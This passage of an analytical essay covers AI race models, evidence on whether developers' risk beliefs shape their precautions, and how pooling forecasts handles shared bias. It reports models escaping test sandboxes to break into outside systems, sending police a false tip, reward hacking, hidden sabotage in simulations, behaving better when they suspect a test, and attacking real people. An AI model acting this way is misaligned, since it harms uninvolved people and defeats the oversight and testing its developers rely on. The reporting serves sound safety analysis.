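Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because a group of five people who think alike is less likely to include one who mistakenly goes ahead with a bad idea. They also make the average of the group's judgments less useful, because fewer errors cancel out. A shared bias would be worse still, because averaging would not remove it.

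Private gains make the curse stronger. Suppose each developer will overlook half a unit of harm because a release brings it customers and investment. Each developer then releases whenever its estimate is above −0.5, and the chance that at least one of five independent developers releases rises from 58% to 84%.

### A race in which nobody misjudges the danger

Competition can produce a disaster even if every developer knows the risk exactly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, finishes first. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

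A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, losing to a rival's safe system is as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cost is that the team has a less safe system in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

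s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n).

At that level, no team can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs the same, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to µ = 2, so the best possible team's head start is twice what any team could gain by dropping every precaution.

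| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The figures are the probability of disaster. Less enmity between teams always lowers this probability. Adding teams usually raises it, but a larger field can be safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

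A perfect pooled forecast would change nothing in this race, because the teams already agree about the danger. But how much risk they take depends heavily on how bad they think a disaster would be compared with losing. A leader who thinks extinction is vastly worse than a rival's success has an e close to 0, and if all five teams held this view, they would choose complete safety. Persuading leaders that a disaster would be far worse than losing could therefore make the race safer, even though correcting their probability estimates would not.

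### What happens when developers watch one another

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that the same knowledge can reassure competitors who turn out to be far apart. In its model, a race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead is likely to decide the winner.

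In these models, competitors choose their precautions only once, but real developers can see a rival slow down and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far ahead that firm is.

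If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race at top speed, and they can keep to a safe pace without any law. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and this middle range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms that keep pace with safety research each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit rate, compared with 0.34 if they both race, so both would prefer to go slowly. But a firm slightly ahead that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it will not slow down alone.

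In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms agree about the hazard. Suppose instead that one believes it is 0.4 and the other 0.9. By the same formulas, the less worried firm expects a payoff of 0.42 from racing and 0.40 from going slowly, so it races. The more worried firm then does best by racing too. Stopping wouldn't change the danger, which depends only on the more capable firm. In this case the least worried developer sets the risk for everyone, provided it can reach the frontier. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" therefore matters less here than the view of someone who runs a company able to train the most capable model.

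Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because cheating is more profitable when a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of hazard, a long enough delay in detection destroys the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, but this model seems the better guide to companies that deal with each other repeatedly over years. The earlier model may fit better near the end of the race, if the first company to finish gets a lasting advantage and nobody has time to respond.

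### Why a worried leader may also proceed

A developer can lead the race without being the least worried. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence. With enough competitors, the firms race even though they expect reaching that goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the same account, this could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for rules that would bind everyone.

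David Tan takes the argument further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a rival will certainly deploy a dangerous system if you do not, and that either system has a probability d of causing a disaster that costs you D. Winning safely is worth V to you, and losing to a safe rival is worth nothing. Then

deploying first is worth (1 − d) × V − d × D, and waiting is worth −d × D.

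The difference is (1 − d) × V whatever D is, so a leader who becomes convinced that the disaster would be ten times worse still deploys. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race, because the winner's prize would be as large as before.

The disaster drops out of the calculation only because waiting does nothing to prevent it. If waiting lowered the probability to d′, perhaps because the rival also slowed or was more careful, the advantage of deploying would become (1 − d) × V − (d − d′) × D, and waiting would be better if D were large enough. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals can cooperate if the expected loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*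 (2026) models two countries, and its answer also depends on the level of risk and on how far apart the competitors are.

Fear of a worse rival can therefore be a good reason to proceed, but only if taking part makes the world safer than staying out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control because they find falling behind unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that even winning the race with a well-aligned system would leave other dangers, such as people using that system to cause a catastrophe.

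Experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who got further won a prize. But the more often winners had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything they had earned, up to a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

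Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices, but the other player's moves did. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were 80–90% higher if the rival had played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker. This tendency fits poorly with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whose model predicts that a weak competitor that is behind will often hold back until it has caught up.

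If developers behave like these players, one careless company could make the others less careful without changing anybody's opinion about AI. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their planned comparisons had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings in a game of about nine rounds, and a company deciding whether to endanger everyone might act differently.

### Do optimists end up in charge?

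People who think a project is too dangerous are less likely to found it, join it or stay long enough to lead it. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem in their own proposal that the people able to take a step should vote on whether to take it. Some people are unable to take the step only because they judged it harmful and never developed the means, so the vote would leave out many who oppose it.

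The effect could be large. In the earlier example, the release had a true value of −1. If thousands of potential founders make estimates that are right on average, but only those with a positive estimate start companies, the founders' average estimate will be about +0.5. Selection gives the founders a shared bias even though their errors were originally independent, so pooling their opinions would support the release.

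There is little evidence that this happens in AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, against 28% of the public. Optimists choosing to work on AI could explain this gap, but so could people growing fonder of a subject as they work on it, or knowing more about its uses. The two groups largely agreed on the main harms, starting with disinformation, and differed much more on whether AI would benefit people.

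Whether companies attract less worried people is a separate question, since 77% of those researchers worked at universities or research organisations. In the same survey, 3% said existential risk worried them most, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was about the same in academia and industry. In Field's 2025 survey, people in industry were only slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Neither result suggests that people in industry are much less worried, but the industry category includes many companies that will never train a frontier model.

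Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, including 11 current or former employees of frontier developers, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical that AI could improve itself explosively. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Frontier developers may therefore attract people who believe AI will be extremely powerful, which gives them reason for both hope and fear. This is only a plausible reading, because the interviews were few and some were arranged through personal contacts.

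No study compares the founders of frontier developers with equally qualified people who decided against founding one. The founders' public statements don't fit the idea that the least worried people start these companies, since Amodei and Musk have both given higher risk estimates than the typical AI researcher. Such founders may instead be more confident that their own company will handle the danger better than its rivals. A leader can put the chance of disaster at 25% and still go ahead, believing that it would be 30% if they stayed out. A pooled estimate of the overall risk won't show whether that belief is wrong. Forecasters would have to estimate the risk twice, once with the company in the race and once without it.

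## Does greater worry change what developers do?

If risk estimates drive decisions, companies with more worried leaders should isolate their models more strictly, test them more thoroughly and accept longer delays. The records of 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction only loosely. Altman has been far less specific about the danger than Amodei, yet OpenAI took some of the most disruptive precautions of the period, mostly after an accident.

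### Isolation before and after an accident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face but did not touch OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later and announced this the next day.

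OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, carried out an independent investigation. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing for its own inquiry. Pausing research may have cost the company far more.

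OpenAI also changed its view of the accident, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Fixing the security flaw is enough if that is the only fault, but if models look for such flaws whenever a task is hard, the company also has to change how the models tend to behave.

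Preventing the accident did not require anyone to worry more about extinction. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. These precautions had a high r in the inequality from the first section and, because OpenAI had already built them, a fairly low C, so even a leader with quite a modest p should have wanted them.

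The company also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this kind of behaviour was, and testing resumed once staff had repaired the affected system. However worried those leaders were about AI in general, they did not recognise this warning and so could not act on it.

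Anthropic had a similar gap. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review records of its own tests, and it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Internet access had been left open by mistake in a test environment run by another organisation, so the models did not need to break out. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

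Anthropic's greater worry had led to some protection, though in a different area. In April, before any of these accidents, it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. The effort covered the company's own computing clusters, accounts and internal agents, but by Anthropic's own account it missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

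After the accidents, the two companies' precautions became more alike. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it built software to block escape attempts in real time. It now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real testing begins. It also asks them to check that every task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task in the intended way often looks for another way. OpenAI had seen this in July, when 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another during the break-in came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

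In October, Anthropic went further by extending an existing block on live internet access to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It did so after finding more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites. One model ran commands on a university's server to complete a calculation. On 18 July, another sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, and the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

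These cases did very little harm, so the suspension is better evidence of caution than a response to a disaster would be. But Anthropic had also just had to brief the White House about what its models had done on government websites, and even a company with no fear of human extinction would want to avoid doing that again. The suspension also means testers learn less about how models behave on the live internet, because Anthropic dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

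### What companies test, and what a pass is worth

Anthropic publishes long assessments of whether its models might act against people's interests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently. Another Anthropic assessment rates the overall risk in almost the same words. The company blacked out some passages of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, but showed them to an internal team whose job is to challenge the analysis. It also promised to show them to some outside reviewers, and asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate.

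These findings are consistent with Amodei's 25%, because the reports cover existing models and his estimate also includes future ones. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, was an internal reviewer of the 2025 report. The difference between current and future risk helps explain how worried people can keep releasing models, since each decision depends on the risk that one more model adds, which may be tiny.

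Small risks add up, however. If 30 releases each carried an independent 0.5% chance of disaster, each would fall below the 1% threshold in the first section's example, but together they would carry a 14% chance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used "Faust parameter" to mean the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each model separately, because humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, at 2% each).

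Other companies test for different things. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that a monitor found signs of deception in the model's reasoning in 2.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. xAI's card for Grok 4, from the same month, reports that the model answered dishonestly 43% of the time when a test pressured it to lie. Because the tests differ, these figures do not show that Grok 4 was twenty times as deceptive as GPT-5. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 assessed ability rather than inclination, and concluded that the model was not skilled enough to evade supervision. Meta's framework of that year concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and did not cover a model's own goals.

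Even a shared test is a poor basis for ranking companies. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2026, models from several developers had the chance to sabotage code, help cover up fraud or manipulate an evaluation. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one scenario Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The researchers chose scenarios likely to expose failures and warned that 20 runs per model were too few for a general safety ranking.

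Developers do sometimes stop work because of test results. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing the task. One symptom was that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. In April the company paused changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. These checks still depend on people, and in some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

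To find out what those faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its enclosure and attacked other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons if that satisfied the grader. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that clean training data is worth spending money on. It is weaker evidence about the released models, because Anthropic compared them in simulations, and a model may be able to tell that it is in a simulation.

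UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) shows how serious this difficulty has become. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Suppose that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, testers will see misbehaviour in

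0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36% of them.

If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, the true rate there would be more than seven times as high.

Models do not all change their behaviour this much. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely when it thought it was being evaluated. According to Upstox, the company did not believe this was hiding important problems, because it had also examined the model's internals and watched how it behaved in pilot use. Häggström, however, calls the testing procedure largely circular, because testers can trust the results only if the model lacks the ability and the inclination to deceive them, which is what they are trying to establish. His objection applies to tests that rely on what a model does and writes. It is weaker against evidence from ordinary use, or from inspecting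 the model's internals, provided that those methods work.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. During a test by the British institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model seems to believe that the situation isn't real.

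A developer therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. A project leader who thinks the risk is low has good reason to reconsider after a failure, but a worried leader should not be much reassured by a pass.

### Delays and restricted releases

Altman began talking about slowing down within about a week of disclosing the accident. Gold quotes him in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* as saying that developers may have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's possible skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's own rules required the slowdown until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had committed to such a step for cyber reasons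 before.

A week later, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Then, on 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

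The two companies differed less than it seemed. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped the riskier part of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some of the environments were still out of use. Neither company had stopped all work, and Fortune reports that OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, other research and customer products. OpenAI cites the pause as proof that it keeps its promise to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. It did keep the promise, but the sacrifice was moderate. By October the public was using the delayed model as GPT-6 Astra, less than three months after OpenAI had slowed it down.

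Anthropic has mostly restricted access to its models instead of slowing their development. It lets selected partners use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and offers the public models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. When it released a safer version of Mythos in June, its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Restricting access limits who can misuse the model, but does nothing about what the model might do inside Anthropic or at a partner, and the British institute's July accident happened while a trusted tester was using a model.

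Meta held its Muse models back for several months over safety and security, even though Zuckerberg opposes a general slowdown. The Next Web reported in October that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi had scored 33%, so the precaution cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Twelve days after the launch, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. A company cannot recall or isolate copies that others have downloaded.

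Competition also pushes developers toward less caution. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to test new models from several months to a few days, and people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Automation could explain part of the reduction, but it could not help outside testers who needed weeks to think of a new way for a model to fail.

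| Company | What its leader has said | Isolation and testing | Delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Cut all internal evaluations off from the live internet; publishes assessments of sabotage risk | Paused riskier training for several weeks; limited access to Mythos; dropped its earlier promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Altman: the bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Isolated its research systems after the July accident; extended its monitoring | Paused some training for two weeks; held back its largest run; slowed Astra |
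| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: the risk is non-zero | Tests whether models could evade supervision | Hassabis endorsed slower progress |
| xAI | Musk: about 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | Published a rate of dishonest answers | Musk endorsed slower progress |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: each company can judge for itself | 2025 framework concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons | Held Muse back for several months |
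| Moonshot | – | Removed cyberattack material from training | Published the weights twelve days after launch |

Musk has given one of the highest estimates in the table, and Zuckerberg has argued hardest against a common slowdown, but it was Zuckerberg's company that held a product back for months. Six companies are too few for a correlation to mean much. The entries also differ in kind, since a leader's endorsement requires no sacrifice until it leads to a delay.

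### Other reasons to be careful

Following a single company over time is more informative than comparing several, because more of its circumstances stay the same. Altman described the bad case as "lights out" in January 2023, but OpenAI did not pause its training over safety in this way until August 2026. Because he had expressed that fear for three and a half years, it cannot by itself explain the timing, but the accident and Astra's test results can. They may have led to the pause by raising Altman's own estimate of the risk, since he began to talk about pacing soon after the accident, or by exposing OpenAI to lawsuits and embarrassment. The pause does not show which, because either would have produced it.

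Anthropic's record counts just as much against the idea that worry leads to caution. In February 2026, five months after Amodei gave his 25% estimate, the company dropped its commitment to pause. It still feared AI but had come to believe that pausing alone would not reduce the danger, so p stayed high while r fell.

Capability matters because a developer has no reason to restrict a model that cannot carry out attacks. OpenAI tightened its controls when Astra approached a threshold the company had defined years earlier. A company with weaker models might have done nothing that summer, even if its leader were terrified. Companies also have to satisfy governments. US officials were working out how to review new models before release when OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay Astra.

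Financial incentives can favour either speed or restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which rewards growth but makes a scandal expensive. OpenAI has since said it will not go public in 2026 while its safety work continues, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That could be a real sacrifice, or the company may have expected a share sale to go badly so soon after the accident. Losing staff is also expensive. Axios lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including its heads of ethics and of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

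To isolate the effect of belief, a researcher would need to compare two companies with equally capable models, the same legal duties and the same recent accidents, but leaders who disagreed about the danger. No such pair exists. The best evidence that belief has an effect is what Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, before the summer's accidents, when it discarded training, froze its environments and moved engineers to security. But the company also had ordinary business reasons to do this, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product and a good model is a target for theft.

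### Managers and engineers at NASA

Project leaders and staff can disagree about a danger inside a single organisation, as they did at NASA over the Space Shuttle. The Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the official inquiry, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

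Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% if the engineers' estimate of 1% per flight was right, and 0.025% if the managers' estimate was right. The engineers' estimate therefore made a loss almost 900 times as likely. Anyone who had thought the two groups equally credible before the accident should have been almost certain afterwards that the managers were wrong. In total, the programme lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

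Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding, or they might have sincerely believed in it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and Feynman also objected that managers judged such damage acceptable because those flights had survived. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

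OpenAI's missed warnings resemble the second explanation. Some people at the company had seen the dangerous behaviour, but those who let testing resume did not understand what it meant. The other half of the pattern, a huge difference between managers' and engineers' estimates, is much less evident. Amodei and Hubinger, Anthropic's chief executive and its head of alignment science, have both given figures above 10%. An AI accident also could not show as clearly as a shuttle accident which side was right. Shuttle engineers knew how individual parts had performed and could look up the results of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. AI researchers have no such record, and their companies have not published estimates of the chance of a serious accident per release, so the Hugging Face break-in could not prove anyone's estimate wrong.

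### Dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes worries about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI can do, but Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of failing to see the danger. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, as Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays from the Wall Street Journal.

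In posts reproduced in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon, who left Anthropic, writes that his former colleagues believe they have to do the dangerous work themselves because they expect nobody else to behave responsibly. He thinks anyone who accepts this reasoning should be extraordinarily sure that there is no better option. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet.

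The two men apparently agree that the danger is grave but differ over whether taking part in the race makes a catastrophe less likely, so a better estimate of p would not have settled their disagreement. Coxon was fairly hopeful about coordination and thought that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement among American developers more feasible. A forecast of whether such an agreement would hold might have mattered more to his decision, and to Anthropic's, than another forecast of extinction.

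The dispute at OpenAI concerns whom its safety researchers may talk to. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the company's and the researchers' accounts that month. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the organisation that had helped investigate the July accident. He says talking to METR was his job.

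Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the three broke a reasonable rule, whether OpenAI enforced a rule more harshly because of what they were saying, or both. The effect on everyone else at the company is the same either way. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If staff now think they could be fired for raising a warning, the next team that notices something odd in a test has a reason to keep quiet, even if OpenAI's leaders want to hear about it.

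## Does pooling remove shared bias or only individual error?

If employees are afraid to criticise their company openly, the company could collect anonymous forecasts from them and average the answers. This would bring out opinions that people now keep to themselves. Whether the average would be more accurate than one employee's forecast depends on how much the employees disagree and whether most of them are wrong in the same direction.

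### The error identity

Take a yes-or-no question, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Several people each give a probability, and the pool is the simple average of their forecasts. As Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues show in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026),

(pool − y)² = average of (forecast − y)² − average of (forecast − pool)².

The pool's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Each member's error is the difference between their forecast and the pool plus the difference between the pool and the outcome, y. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the forecasts above the pool balance those below it. This is algebra, so it holds for any set of forecasts, and it also holds if y is the true probability instead of the outcome.

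The first section described two groups of five researchers estimating a risk whose true value is 3%. The group that answered 1% to 5% has an average squared error of 2, in squared percentage points, and a variance of 2, so the pool's error is zero. The group that answered 0.2% to 0.6% has an average squared error of 6.78 and a variance of only 0.02, so pooling reduces its squared error only slightly, to 6.76.

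Now suppose that each forecast equals the truth plus a shared bias b, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error of a pool of n people is

b² + σ² / n.

If the shared bias b and the standard deviation σ of individual errors are both 2 percentage points, the expected squared error is 8 for one forecaster, 4.8 for the average of five and 4.04 for the average of a hundred. Independent errors cancel as the group grows, but every forecast has the same bias, so the average has it too and its expected squared error stays above 4.

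A more varied group isn't necessarily more accurate, though people sometimes take the identity to mean that it is. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes this reading, because a group can have a high variance only if its members' average error is at least as high. Suppose a sixth researcher joins the group clustered around 0.4%. If the newcomer says 10%, the average rises to 2%, much nearer the true figure of 3%. If the newcomer says 50%, the variance is far greater, but the average jumps to 8.7%, further from 3% than before. A new forecaster helps by having errors that offset those of the others.

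The identity also compares the pool's squared error with the average squared error of its members. One terrible forecaster can raise that average and make it easy to beat. Beating most of the members is harder. In *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), which used real forecasts of the US economy, the pool beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of cases.

Aitchison and colleagues measured what different kinds of forecaster add, using AI models on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. They tried every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from five models. The best team included Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own. Without it, the best available score fell by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because those two models made very similar predictions. The sample is small and the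 exact sizes are uncertain, but the result is what we would expect from the identity. A company that polls another hundred engineers from the same teams may likewise gain very little.

### When pooling makes the wrong decision more likely

In the earlier example of five developers, releasing a system has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they also share an optimism of 1.5, which raises a typical estimate to +0.5. The table shows how often they would wrongly release the system at this and lower levels of shared optimism.

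| Shared optimism | One developer alone | Average of the five is positive | At least one of the five goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.3% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 13% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 87% | 99.7% |

Following the average is still better than leaving every developer free to act, whatever the bias. But when the shared optimism is 1.5, the average is wrong more often than a single developer deciding alone. A single developer's errors are large enough to make the estimate negative 31% of the time, which leads to the right decision by luck. Averaging cancels most of those errors, so the estimate stays reliably close to +0.5.

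The average is still more accurate, with an expected squared error of 2.45 compared with 3.25 for one developer. A pool can therefore score better than its members and still lead to worse decisions, if the shared bias is large enough to put the typical estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

Something similar happens when people guess quantities. In one experiment in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), participants guessed the number of pages in a book, and their average estimate was 28.4% too low. Beyond a certain size, larger groups were less likely to come close to the right answer. When people estimated the length of a paper strip, their average estimate was only 1.8% too low, and larger groups kept doing better.

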